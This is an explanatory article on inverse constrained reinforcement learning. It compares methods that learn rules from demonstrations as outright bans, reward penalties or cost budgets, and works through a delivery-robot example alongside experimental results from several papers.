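# Learning from demonstrations whether a rule is absolute or tradeable: inverse constrained reinforcement learning

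## Demonstrations, rewards and three ways to write a rule

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers unwritten rules from behaviour. A learner watches people or machines carry out a task whose rewards it already knows, and looks for states or actions they avoid for reasons the rewards don't explain. This is useful because many rules are hard to write down. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of merging on a motorway, where the gap a driver should leave depends on speed, traffic and weather.

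*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with two bridges and a lion. An agent earns more reward the sooner it reaches a goal, and in its simulator the lower bridge is the quickest way there. In the real world, a lion sits on that bridge, so an expert who knows this takes the upper one. A learner who sees the expert give up reward can conclude that something is wrong with the lower bridge without finding out what. It is harder to tell how serious the problem is, because the expert would make the same choice if the lower bridge had no lion but charged a toll slightly worse than the longer walk.

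### The decision problem

Researchers in this field usually describe a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states (the situations an agent can be in), the actions available in each state, transition probabilities for each next state after each action, and a reward, which is a number for each state and action. Most versions add a discount factor that makes later reward count for less. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action.

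A policy gives, for each state, a probability for each action. An agent that follows a policy produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. The reward of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards along it. A demonstration is a recorded trajectory of someone doing the task.

The nominal model is the learner's MDP before any unknown rule is added. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) describes a generic nominal model of a car, with speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car on a particular road may face a speed limit of 100 km/h and have an engine that manages only 4 m/s². Both limits would appear in the data as things the driver never does, although the first is a law and the second is physical. Scobee and Sastry also let the nominal model describe the environment at an earlier time.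 In one experiment, they learned a reward from people walking through an empty space, then used later walks to detect a new obstacle.

In an invented example, office staff drive a delivery robot by remote control to show it how to bring parcels to a lift. The short route runs through a staff-only room and has a total reward of −4, while a detour around the room has a total reward of −6. The nominal model contains both routes and no rule about the room. Going through the room therefore brings 2 more reward than avoiding it, and this difference is the gain from violation.

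### Demonstrators who are good but not perfect

People don't always take the best route, so a learner needs some account of how often they take a worse one. The standard account is the maximum-entropy model of Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Scobee and Sastry write it with an extra parameter, beta:

P(trajectory) = exp(beta × reward of the trajectory) / Z

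Here Z is the sum of the same exponential over every possible trajectory, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by exp(beta). The name comes from the derivation. Ziebart and colleagues looked for the distribution over paths that matches the demonstrators' average features (miles of motorway, number of left turns) and otherwise assumes as little as possible. The solution has this exponential form.

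With beta = 1 and no rule about the room, exp(−4) is about 0.0183 and exp(−6) about 0.0025, so the staff should take the short route 88% of the time and the detour 12%. Beta measures how closely they follow the reward. At beta = 0 they take each route half the time. At beta = 2 the detour's share falls to 1.8%, and it approaches zero as beta goes to infinity. Only the product of beta and the reward affects behaviour, so a careless demonstrator with a lot at stake can behave identically to a careful one with little at stake. Scobee and Sastry therefore drop beta and let the scale of the reward absorb it.

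Ziebart and colleagues' model assigns probabilities to whole trajectories. In their example, three equally good paths lead from A to B, and two of them share the first step. Their model gives each path a probability of one third. A model that assigns probabilities action by action gives the separate path one half and the other two one quarter each, even though the separate path is no better. The formula is exact only when actions have deterministic outcomes. When outcomes are uncertain, Ziebart and colleagues multiply by the transition probabilities, an approximation that assumes chance has a limited effect on behaviour.

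They tested the model on GPS records of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers over twelve weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles of driving. On 7,403 trips held out of training, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. A model that picked the fastest route reached 72.4%, and the best rival that learned from the same data reached 77.7%. This is decent evidence that the model predicts ordinary choices, though it beat the rival only narrowly. It is weaker evidence for what the model implies about very rare choices, and inferring rules depends heavily on those implications.

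### From behaviour back to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) finds a reward function that explains observed behaviour. In the maximum-entropy version, the reward is a weighted sum of features, and the learner adjusts the weights until its expected feature counts match those in the demonstrations.

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls inferring a reward from behaviour ill-posed because infinitely many reward functions could explain what an expert does. For example, a reward of zero everywhere explains any demonstration, because it makes every behaviour optimal. The maximum-entropy assumption determines the distribution over trajectories for a given reward, but it does not guarantee that the recovered reward is the one the demonstrator had.

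ICRL narrows the problem by taking the reward as given and inferring only the constraints. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, explain that it is hard to tell whether a demonstrator is obeying a constraint, maximising a reward or doing both. Anwar and colleagues defend assuming a known reward because most tasks have the form "do this without doing that", and the "do this" part is usually easy to write as a reward. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, object that real drivers want different things under the same speed limits, and their method learns individual preferences and shared constraints together.

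For some purposes, a large negative reward for entering the room is enough, and no separate constraint is needed. But Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that, except in a few degenerate cases, a single ordinary (Markov) reward cannot reproduce a ranking of policies that puts one objective strictly ahead of another. The same holds for maximising one objective provided that another reaches a threshold. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already shown that Markov rewards cannot capture some sets of acceptable behaviours.

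The delivery robot shows how this happens if the building gets a third route, through the basement, that has a reward of −20 and never enters the room. Suppose the building's owner puts the rule first and the reward second, so that any policy that never enters the room beats any policy that sometimes does. The owner then prefers always using the basement to taking the detour 99 times in 100 and going through the room once. If a penalty of 1,000 for entering the room replaces the rule, the mixed policy has an average reward of −15.98 against −20 for the basement, so it ranks higher. A bigger penalty doesn't fix this, because a policy that enters the room rarely enough will still rank above the basement.

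But the best policy in both versions is to always take the detour. Skalse and Abate concede that for any single stationary and deterministic policy, some reward makes it optimal. They care about the whole ranking of policies because training in a complex environment seldom finds the best one, so the order of the others matters. This is a problem for learning from demonstrations, because a demonstrator who always picks the best route shows only the top of the ranking, where a prohibition and a large penalty agree.

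### One rule, written three ways

The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which ICRL papers take from Altman (1999), keeps the rule separate from the reward. It adds a cost function and a budget to an MDP. The cost function assigns a non-negative cost to each state and action. The agent has to find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost stays within the budget. In the robot's case, the cost is 1 for entering the room and 0 for everything else, so the expected cost is the share of runs that go through the room.

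A hard constraint forbids certain states or actions, whatever their reward. Scobee and Sastry define it as a set of state-action pairs that they delete from the MDP. The set can cover a place, a type of action, or anything with a given feature, such as every tile of a certain colour. If this leaves a state with no actions, they also delete any action certain to lead there. The maximum-entropy formula is unchanged, except that trajectories containing a deleted pair get probability zero and Z sums over the remaining trajectories. For the robot, the probability of the short route drops from 88% to 0% and that of the detour rises to 100%.

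A budget of zero also makes a constraint hard, because non-negative costs can average zero only if no violation ever occurs. Liu and colleagues state the condition more generally, as a budget equal to the lowest cost any trajectory can have. Anwar and colleagues represent the constraint with a neural network whose outputs lie strictly between 0 and 1, so every policy has some cost and none could meet a budget of exactly zero. They set a very small budget instead. Gaurav and colleagues object to hard constraints where outcomes are uncertain, because an agent there can rarely reduce the probability of a violation to zero.

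A penalty leaves the forbidden option available but lowers its reward. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a driver who breaks the speed limit in an emergency, and defines the demonstrator's true reward as the nominal reward minus a penalty for each violation. In its grid-world experiments an ordinary step lowers the reward by 4 and a violation lowers it by 50, so breaking the rule increases the total reward if it saves at least thirteen steps. If the penalty for entering the staff room is w, the short route's reward becomes −4 − w, and with beta = 1 the staff use it with probability 1/(1 + exp(w − 2)). At w = 2 the two routes are equally likely. At w = 5 the staff go through the room in 4.7% of runs, and at w = 10 in about one run in 3,000, but the probability is exactly zero only if w is infinite.

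Writing the rule as a budget limits the expected total cost, not the cost of each run. Gaurav and colleagues explain this with the instruction "do not use more than 3 units of energy". As a hard constraint it applies to every run, but as a budget it applies to the average, so some runs may use 4 units if others use 2. A budget of 0.05 on the staff room lets the robot go through it in one run in twenty. A robot that maximised its reward perfectly would use the whole budget, for an average reward of −5.9.

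A budget limits the number of violations, while a penalty subtracts a fixed amount of reward for each one. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), a paper on deep learning in general, shows that a penalty can be a poor substitute for a budget. In its example, the goal is to minimise cos(x), for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin(x) below some level between 0 and 1. If one adds c × sin(x) to the objective instead, every c below 1 gives the solution that ignores the limit, and every c above 1 gives sin(x) = 0, which is stricter than required. No value of c makes sin(x) equal the limit, which is the correct solution. The perfectly reward-maximising robot behaves in much the same way. It always uses the room when w is below 2 and never when w is above 2. At exactly 2, every mixture is equally good, so the penalty gives no reason to settle on one run in twenty. Ramirez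 and colleagues limit their criticism to non-negotiable requirements, and accept that a penalty may better describe a preference that people would trade against other things.

Penalties can sometimes enforce a limit. According to *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, smooth penalties on overshooting a budget typically match the budgeted problem exactly only as their coefficient goes to infinity, while certain non-smooth penalties can match it at a finite value. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (2026), a case study of heating and ventilation control, formulates one service requirement in three ways. The first gives it a fixed weight in the reward. The second raises the weight for as long as the average violation in training exceeds a threshold, which limits the average violation but not the violation at any single step. The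 third corrects each action, before the system carries it out, to one that a model predicts will meet the requirement. Only the third applies the requirement to each action, and it depends on the model being right.

Papers use "soft constraint" in two senses. Glazier and colleagues use it for a penalty, while Anwar and colleagues, Gaurav and colleagues and the survey by Liu and colleagues use it for a cost budget above zero. Gaurav and colleagues note that earlier probabilistic constraints, including the penalty kind, are not the soft constraints of a CMDP. Two papers that both report learning soft constraints may therefore have learned quantities that can't be compared directly, because a penalty is measured in units of reward and a budget in units of cost.

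Finally, suppose the staff drive the robot to the lift ten times and take the detour every time. The nominal model gives ten detours in a row a probability of less than one in a billion, so it is almost certainly missing something. Deleting the room from the map would explain the runs. So would a penalty of 10, which makes the short route so unattractive that ten detours are to be expected. A budget of one visit in a thousand explains them about as well. These runs alone therefore don't show whether the room is forbidden or merely discouraged.

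## Rules as forbidden states and actions

Researchers who treat rules as exclusions would explain the ten detours by deleting the staff room from the robot's map. Their main reason is that some rules forbid things outright. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, write that an autonomous vehicle "absolutely must avoid collision, not simply give collisions a cost penalty". Scobee and Sastry make the same point about hitting pedestrians, and Anwar and colleagues add that physical laws also impose hard limits.

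Chou and colleagues also argue that if a learner represents a rule as a penalty, it becomes unclear whether a demonstrator moved in a certain way to avoid the penalty or to do better on the original task. A penalty learned on one task may then fail on another with a different objective. A ban on entering the staff room has no size to estimate wrongly, and it stays the same whether the robot is carrying parcels or urgent medicine.

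### Better routes that nobody took

Chou and colleagues assume that demonstrators do a task as well as the rules allow. If the learner finds a shorter route than a demonstrator's that breaks no known rule, that route must break an unknown one. The learner generates many shorter routes by random sampling and divides the space into cells. It then searches for a set of forbidden cells that includes at least one cell on every shorter route and none that the demonstrators passed through.

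Usually several forbidden sets fit the demonstrations. In one example, a 5-by-5 grid contains a hidden U-shaped forbidden region. Any of the 25 cells could be forbidden, which gives about 34 million candidate sets. Four demonstrations reduce these to 256 if the learner infers only that the cells the demonstrators visited are safe. If it also infers that every shorter route they avoided contains a forbidden cell, 3 sets remain. More demonstrations can't reduce this to 1, because only two cells remain in doubt and no task has a shorter route that passes through just one of them.

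A more general limit applies to the states that a learner can be certain are forbidden, meaning those that belong to every forbidden set that fits the data. Chou and colleagues prove that if the system can move at most a distance d in one time step, all of these states lie within d of the edge of the forbidden region. A route that goes deeper has already passed through states near the edge, and forbidding those is enough to explain why the demonstrator avoided it. The learner therefore cannot prove that states deeper than d are forbidden, however many demonstrations it sees.

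People rarely act optimally, so Chou and colleagues relaxed the inference for steering data from a driving simulator. They treated a route as certainly forbidden only if its cost was below 90% of the driver's. Above that, the probability that the route was forbidden fell to zero as the two costs became equal. The error in the recovered obstacle was higher than in any of their other experiments.

### The likeliest exclusion

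Scobee and Sastry build on this reasoning but object that it gives no principled way to choose among the constraint sets that fit the demonstrations. Chou and colleagues let the user supply a preference, for example for smooth regions, but don't say how to pick one. Scobee and Sastry instead choose the constraint set that makes the demonstrations most probable. They treat all constraint sets as equally likely beforehand, so by Bayes' rule this is also the most probable set given the demonstrations.

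For N independent demonstrations from the maximum-entropy model, the probability under a constraint set C is

P(demonstrations | C) = exp(total reward of the demonstrations) / Z(C)^N

provided that C leaves every demonstration possible. If C rules out even one, the probability is zero. Z(C) is the sum of exp(reward) over all the trajectories that C permits. The rewards and the demonstrations are fixed, so the learner can raise the probability only by making Z(C) smaller, which means removing trajectories. Removing a trajectory subtracts exp(its reward) from the sum, and that quantity is proportional to the trajectory's probability in the nominal model. The likeliest constraint set is therefore the one that removes the most nominal probability without removing any demonstration.

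In the delivery robot's case, the sum is 0.0208 before the learner adds a rule. Banning the staff room removes the short route and leaves only the detour's 0.0025, so the ten detours then have probability 1.

The learner could also ban the basement, whose reward is −20. No demonstration uses it, so the demonstrations would still be possible. Z(C) would shrink by about one part in ten million, which would make the ten detours very slightly more probable.

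### Stopping the search from banning everything

The basement illustrates a general problem. Banning anything that does not appear in the demonstrations never worsens the learner's fit to them and often improves it a little. Scobee and Sastry point out that if the learner may ban any set of states and actions, the best choice is always to ban everything that nobody demonstrated. The robot could then do only what the staff had already done.

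They consider three remedies. A designer could limit the search to a list of plausible rules, but someone has to write the list. The learner could be penalised for each extra constraint, but the number of combinations it would have to compare grows exponentially. They choose the third, which is to add one small constraint at a time, each banning a single state, action or feature, such as a tile colour.

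At each step, the learner calculates the share of trajectories in its current model that touch each candidate at least once. It discards any candidate that a demonstration touched, bans the remaining one with the largest share, and repeats the calculation with that ban in place. Scobee and Sastry adapted this calculation from an algorithm by Ziebart and colleagues for the expected number of times a trajectory meets a feature. They count each trajectory only once because banning a tile removes the whole trajectory, however many times it crosses that tile.

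This greedy procedure may miss the best combination. Choosing a fixed number of sets that together cover as much as possible is the maximum coverage problem, which is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient way to solve it exactly in general. But Scobee and Sastry carry over a known bound. After i steps, the greedy set removes at least

1 − ((i − 1)/i)^i

of the probability that the best set of i small constraints would remove. This is 100% for one constraint, 75% for two and 70% for three, and it never falls below 63%. The bound guarantees only that the constraints explain the demonstrations nearly as well as possible. They may still be false.

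To decide when the procedure should stop, Scobee and Sastry use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two are identical. The learner compares the distribution of the demonstrations with the one its model predicts, and stops when the best remaining candidate would reduce the divergence by no more than a threshold. Scobee and Sastry rejected a threshold on the probability of the demonstrations because that probability falls as demonstrations are added, even if each one is as likely as before.

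If a candidate would remove a share p of the probability in the current model, adding it lowers the divergence by −ln(1 − p). At the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry used in their main experiments, p has to exceed about 9.5% for the candidate to be added. The formula doesn't include the number of demonstrations, so the stopping rule depends on how much a ban would change behaviour and not on how much evidence there is for it.

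The delivery robot shows that this can go wrong in both directions. After one detour by the staff, the learner would already ban the room because p is 88%, yet staff with no rule would take the detour in 12% of runs. If the route through the room had a reward of −9 instead of −4, staff with no rule would use it in just under 5% of runs. The learner would then never ban the room, even after 10,000 runs in which nobody entered it, too many for chance to explain.

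### A grid and a real obstacle

Scobee and Sastry first tested the method on a 9-by-9 grid. Agents travelled from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, could move to any of the eight neighbouring cells and earned more reward for shorter paths. The true task banned certain states, actions and coloured features, and the method used 100 demonstrations sampled from it. With the threshold at 0.1, it identified feature, action and state constraints in turn that matched those in the true task.

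The method missed the ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. An agent heading for the bottom-right corner would almost never make that move, so banning it removes very little probability. The omission does no harm while the task stays the same, but an agent with a goal in the top-left corner would need to know about the ban.

They also varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, averaging the results over ten draws. Lower thresholds produced more false positives, and more demonstrations produced fewer. The threshold does not depend on the number of demonstrations, so extra ones must help mainly by visiting more places, which rules those places out as candidate constraints. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the learner could match the demonstrations very closely even when many of its constraints were false, so a good fit is poor evidence that the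 constraints are real.

Their second test used 16 volunteers who walked to a fixed point around an obstacle on the floor. The learner divided the floor into cells one foot square and could ban only cells. It found the obstacle in the middle of the room but left some of its cells unbanned, because the bans already in place made visits to those cells unlikely. It also banned three empty cells. A lower threshold would have banned the rest of the obstacle, but might also have banned more empty cells. The result is encouraging for a first trial with people, though it involved only one room, and the rule was to avoid a solid object that nobody would choose to walk through.

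Scobee and Sastry state that their method assumes no demonstration breaks a rule that the learner is to find, and that it is exact only when actions have deterministic outcomes. For uncertain outcomes, they suggest in an appendix that the learner assume someone has already removed the runs that reached a forbidden state. If an action leads to a forbidden state with probability p, the learner sets that probability to zero and divides the probabilities of the action's other outcomes by 1 − p. They stress that this adjustment describes the surviving demonstrations and does not change the real dynamics.

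False positives persist in a recent version of the method. Shah and colleagues keep the greedy search and the threshold but allow demonstrators to have different preferences. On a 6-by-6 grid, 10 simulated demonstrators preferred grass and 10 preferred rocks, and all of them had to avoid water. The learner correctly banned the water tiles but also banned several ordinary tiles that no one had happened to visit. As written, their stopping rule applies the threshold to the total log-likelihood of the demonstrations, while Scobee and Sastry's in effect applies it to the average. With 20 demonstrations and the same threshold, Shah and colleagues' rule would therefore accept constraints with about one-twentieth of the average effect that Scobee and Sastry's requires.

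### Replacing the list with a neural network

Scobee and Sastry's learner requires a finite list of states and actions, and a model of where each action leads. To apply the same idea to simulated robots, whose positions and joint angles vary continuously, Anwar and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no test of whether a state and action are allowed with a neural network. Its output, called zeta, is close to 1 for what it classifies as allowed and close to 0 for what it classifies as forbidden. The zeta of a trajectory is the product of the outputs along it.

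Training alternates between two steps. First, ordinary reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximize reward under the current constraint. Then the learner compares the policy's trajectories with the expert's, raising zeta where the expert goes and lowering it where the policy goes. These changes cancel where the two behave alike, while states and actions that appear only in the policy's trajectories become steadily more forbidden. Because policies are slow to train, the learner updates the network several times for each one, reweights the old trajectories to compensate, and stops these updates early if the network has changed too much.

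A network this flexible could also forbid whatever the expert didn't do. To discourage that, Anwar and colleagues add a regulariser, a term that penalises every output below 1. Forbidding something then improves the training objective only if it explains the expert's behaviour well enough to outweigh the penalty, much as a candidate had to clear the threshold in the greedy search. The penalty applies only to places that the expert or the current policy visits. Elsewhere, the network's output depends on how it happens to extrapolate.

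Anwar and colleagues describe the result as a hard constraint, but mathematically it is always a finite penalty. In the formula for a trajectory's probability, zeta multiplies exp(reward), which has the same effect as adding ln(zeta) to the reward. A zeta of 0 would subtract infinity and exclude the trajectory, but the network's output can only approach 0. With beta at 1, an output of 0.00005 for the staff room is equivalent to a penalty of about 10. They also use reward plus ln(zeta) as the reward in one of the methods they compare with their own.

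The policy must also keep the expected value of 1 − zeta below a limit, which acts as a budget. Anwar and colleagues say they set this limit slightly above zero, but their list of settings gives it as 0.0 for every task. No policy can meet a limit of zero, so the weight on violations would keep rising for as long as training continued. An appendix contains a proof that the procedure recovers a true exclusion, but the proof picks a separate weight for each trajectory, whereas the algorithm uses a single weight for the whole policy. In practice, the network learns a steep penalty, which the training procedure tries to enforce as a ban.

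The method worked well on the three tasks tested. On a small rectangular track, an agent earned 3 points each time it drove onto a tile marked with a dollar. It was meant to drive round the track, but could earn more by stepping back and forth on one tile. After seeing a single expert run of 200 steps, the learner produced an agent that drove round as intended. The other two tasks used simulated walking robots, one with a state described by 113 numbers. Both robots could move backwards more easily than forwards, and a hidden rule banned them from going further back than a certain line. The learned agents matched the expert's performance here too. These results show that the method works with complicated bodies, but they are weaker evidence that it can learn complicated rules, since the robots' rule was defined by one straight line.

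The method in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) assumes that demonstrated actions are safe. It estimates the long-run value of each action and aims to keep the values of undemonstrated actions below those of demonstrated ones.

### What an optimal path reveals about a boundary

Another line of work uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which any optimal solution to a constrained problem has to meet. It writes the rule as a function c that is zero or negative for whatever is allowed and positive for whatever is forbidden. If a demonstrated path is optimal, c is never positive along it. The path also has a multiplier at every moment, a number that is zero or more and measures how strongly the rule constrains the demonstrator. The multiplier can be above zero only where the path touches the boundary of what is allowed,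 which is where c is exactly zero. Wherever a small change to the path would earn more reward, the rule must forbid that change.

A driver may follow the curve of a lake although a straight line would be shorter. Where the path bends for no reason in the reward, it is following a boundary. Papadimitriou and Li (2023), in *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization*, show that such bends can determine a straight boundary exactly. If the state consists of n numbers and the learner knows n independent points where the path touched the boundary, it only has to solve a set of linear equations. Usually the learner doesn't know which points these are, so Papadimitriou and Li search for the boundary and multipliers that come closest to satisfying the optimality conditions, and add boundaries one at a time until the improvement falls below a threshold.

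Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, combine the KKT conditions with Chou's earlier argument about better routes. They define the rule as hard in the strictest sense, requiring c to be zero or negative at every step with probability 1. Their method, CF-KKT, takes the reward as known, represents c with a neural network, and uses the demonstrations to learn a model of how the system moves. It doesn't need to observe any violations, whereas earlier methods for learning constraints from recorded data needed extra recordings that might contain violations and can be dangerous to collect.

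Part of the training applies the KKT conditions to the demonstrations. It penalizes the network for making a demonstrated step forbidden, for leaving a way to earn more reward unexplained, and for assigning a positive multiplier to a step away from the boundary. It also penalizes treating every demonstrated step as far inside the allowed region. The theory requires applying the conditions to whole trajectories, but Zhang and colleagues apply them to each step separately. When they tried whole trajectories, training failed on two robots and produced very little reward on the others.

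The rest of the training uses counterfactuals, which are alternatives that the expert didn't choose. From each 24-step stretch of a demonstration, the learner creates 64 variants by adding random noise to the controls, and predicts where each would lead. It scores each variant by its predicted reward plus an estimate of the reward still to come from the final state, and keeps those that score higher than the expert's own controls. If the expert is optimal and the predictions are exact, every variant it keeps must break the rule somewhere. Otherwise the expert could have followed the variant, carried on from there and earned more without breaking any rule.

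The argument assumes an optimal expert, whereas Scobee and Sastry allow for one who sometimes chooses badly. Provided that the rule is a ban, a single detour by an optimal member of staff would prove that the room is off limits. Zhang and colleagues used one trajectory per robot to estimate a single unknown number in a rule of known form, and came close for three of the four robots. For the fourth, they estimated a limit of −2.05 when the true value was −3.0. They report that the demonstrations for that robot fitted the optimality conditions less well, which suggests that the accuracy of the estimate depends heavily on the expert's quality.

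In tests on five simulated robots, between 92% and 100% of the counterfactual variants that were kept violated the true rules. But the network learns to treat all the steps in such a variant as forbidden on average, although the argument proves only that at least one is. For the HalfCheetah robot, none of the variants broke the rule at the first step and 83% did at the last. Training therefore pushes the network towards banning some safe states.

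In four mazes with hidden obstacles, Zhang and colleagues measured overlap as the area shared by the true and predicted forbidden regions, divided by the area that either covers. CF-KKT averaged 0.707, against 0.425 for ICSDICE, a 2024 method that also learned from 7,000 recorded steps of worse behaviour. For every method, they labelled the 15% of locations with the highest scores as forbidden, so the overlap measures how well a method ranks locations, not whether it could place the boundary correctly by itself. A planner that followed CF-KKT's map still spent between 4% and 9% of its steps inside the real obstacles. Some of this came from the controller cutting corners, since a planner with the true map also spent up to 6% of its steps inside them.

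The robot tasks had no such fixed percentage. The table gives averages over ten training runs. Its last two columns show how much of a separate set of recorded behaviour the true rule and the learned rule each allow.

| Robot and hidden rule | Steps in violation per 1,000, ICSDICE | Steps in violation per 1,000, CF-KKT | Allowed by true rule | Allowed by CF-KKT's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed limit | 87.5 | 2.8 | 77% | 68% |
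| Ant, joint speed limit | 82.3 | 15.3 | 63% | 53% |
| Hopper, foot angle limit | 110.6 | 17.6 | 45% | 24% |
| HalfCheetah, no going behind a line | 83.0 | 54.3 | 51% | 36% |
| Walker, forward speed limit | 170.1 | 74.3 | 26% | 20% |

CF-KKT reduced violations on all five, by 35% to 97%. The Walker still broke its speed limit in about 7% of steps, whereas an absolute rule would hold with probability 1. The policies also learned from recordings of worse behaviour, after the steps forbidden by the learned rule were removed. This training does not prevent a policy from breaking the rule once it is running.

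Zhang and colleagues then tested the parts of the training separately. With the counterfactuals alone, the network banned every recorded step on all five robots, the failure Scobee and Sastry had predicted for an unrestricted search. With the KKT conditions alone, it allowed too much on four of the five. Using both gave rules much closer to the true ones, but still too strict on every robot. The rule learned for the Hopper allowed only about half of what the true rule allows.

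## Rules as penalties added to the reward

People break many rules when they have a good enough reason. The staff who steer the delivery robot might never take it through the staff-only room to deliver stationery, but do so to deliver urgent medicine. A learner that has deleted the room from its map can't represent this. Researchers who treat a rule as a penalty want the learner to find out how much reward a demonstrator will give up rather than break it.

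Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues introduced MESC-IRL (Max Entropy Inverse Soft Constraint IRL), a method for learning these penalties from demonstrations, in *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021). They also fed the learned penalties into a psychological model of how people choose between conflicting goals, and they tested the method further in a 2022 paper. They want machines that make trade-offs as people do, or that can alert people to decisions they could improve.

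### Recovering the price

MESC-IRL assumes that the nominal reward is known and that the demonstrator's true reward is the nominal reward minus a penalty. Both rewards are weighted sums of features, so the penalty is too. On the 9-by-9 grids that Glazier and colleagues borrowed from Scobee and Sastry, each step has 92 features: one for each of the 81 tiles, one for each of the eight directions of movement, and three for the colour of the tile (blue, green or none). MESC-IRL searches for the 92 penalty weights that make the demonstrations most probable under the maximum-entropy model.

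In ordinary maximum-entropy IRL, the learner raises the weight of a feature if demonstrators meet it more often than the current model expects. A penalty enters the reward with a minus sign, which reverses the direction:

change in penalty = step size × (expected count of the feature − average count in the demonstrations)

Suppose the staff take the robot through the room in 1 run out of 20. With no penalty, the model predicts that they do so in 88% of runs, so the gap is 0.83 and the penalty rises. The gap shrinks as the penalty grows, and closes at about 4.9, where the model predicts 5%. The penalty is in the same units as the nominal reward, so a large enough gain can outweigh it. An ordinary parcel has a gain from violation of 2, well below 4.9. If urgent medicine raised the gain to 10, the model would predict that the staff use the room in 99% of runs.

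If the staff never enter the room, the gap never closes. The penalty keeps growing, although each further unit takes about 2.7 times as many updates as the one before. The final penalty then depends mostly on when training stopped, so it isn't an estimate of what would make the staff enter the room.

Even when the staff sometimes use the room, the learner may assign part of the room's penalty to the wrong tiles. Each tile has its own feature, including those on the detour, which the staff use more often than the nominal model expects. The update therefore pushes the detour's penalty below zero, which makes it a bonus. If both start at zero, the room's penalty and the detour's bonus grow at the same speed and stop at about 2.5 each. These values predict the staff's behaviour as well as putting the whole penalty on the room would, but they halve the room's penalty. Glazier and colleagues define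 penalties as non-negative, which would prevent this, but the update formula does not enforce that definition.

The method also covers tasks in which actions have uncertain outcomes, using a later version of the maximum-entropy model that Ziebart and others designed for such tasks. Glazier and colleagues attach a penalty to a whole step, including the resulting state, so the learner can penalize an action's outcome.

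They leave unknown nominal (task) rewards to future work. The method in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) requires knowing only the family of functions that the task reward belongs to. It learns one overall reward and splits it into a task part and a constraint part, choosing the split that makes the policies for the two parts differ most.

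### From a penalty to a probability

Scobee and Sastry's method produces a list of bans, which is hard to compare with a list of prices. Glazier and colleagues therefore convert each penalty into a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that a step is forbidden. They call it zeta, like the network output in Anwar and colleagues' method, but it runs the other way: a value near 1 means forbidden. The formula is

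zeta = 1 / (1 + exp(−(penalty − σ) / σ))

Here σ is a pooled standard deviation. The learner averages the variance of the rewards in the nominal model and the variance of the rewards after subtracting the penalties, then takes the square root.

A penalty equal to σ gives a zeta of 0.5. To compare their results with Scobee and Sastry's, Glazier and colleagues count a constraint as hard if zeta is at least 0.6, which requires a penalty of at least about 1.4 σ. A threshold of 0.7 requires about 1.85 σ. They say they centred the formula on σ so that penalties near zero would get small probabilities, but a step with no penalty still gets 0.27.

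Zeta measures how clearly a penalty stands out from the general variation in reward, which has little to do with whether a demonstrator would refuse to break the rule whatever the reward. In a task with 100 possible steps, all with the same nominal reward, suppose ten steps carry a penalty of 5. The penalties cause all the variation, σ is about 1.06, and zeta for the ten steps is 0.98. A penalty of 5,000 would make σ a thousand times larger and leave zeta at 0.98, so a small penalty and a near-absolute prohibition pass the threshold equally easily.

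If ten other steps are given a penalty of 50, σ rises to about 10.5, and zeta for the steps with a penalty of 5 falls from 0.98 to 0.37. Those steps no longer count as constraints, even though their penalty hasn't changed. Zeta can therefore separate the severe rules in a task from the mild ones, but it does so by comparing them with each other, and people may still be willing to break the severe ones for enough reward.

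Glazier and colleagues say that the threshold is needed only to compare the method with one that learns bans. That is fair, and the penalties themselves are more informative. But Glazier and colleagues also recommend zeta for judging how confident to be in a constraint, and its formula doesn't include the number of demonstrations, so the same penalties give the same zeta whether they were estimated from five runs or five thousand.

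### Tests with a single price

The first test used Scobee and Sastry's grid, with hard constraints and actions that always worked. Glazier and colleagues averaged results over 10 independent sets of 100 demonstrations. They measured false positives and the KL divergence between the demonstrations and the behaviour that the learned constraints predicted. Of the thresholds they tried, 0.6 did best on the two measures together. Thresholds above 0.7 produced fewer false positives but a worse match to the demonstrations, because the learner missed real constraints. MESC-IRL did better than the best version of Scobee and Sastry's method with few demonstrations and about as well with more.

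This is reasonable evidence that a method that learns penalties can also identify absolute rules. The comparison slightly favors the method, because Glazier and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.6 based on results from the one grid they were testing, and it may not be the best value elsewhere.

They then tested the method on random grids, each with six blue tiles, six green tiles and six constrained tiles. The start and the goal were at least eight moves apart. In half of the tests actions always worked, and in the rest each action had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random move. False positives and the divergence both fell sharply as the number of demonstrations grew.

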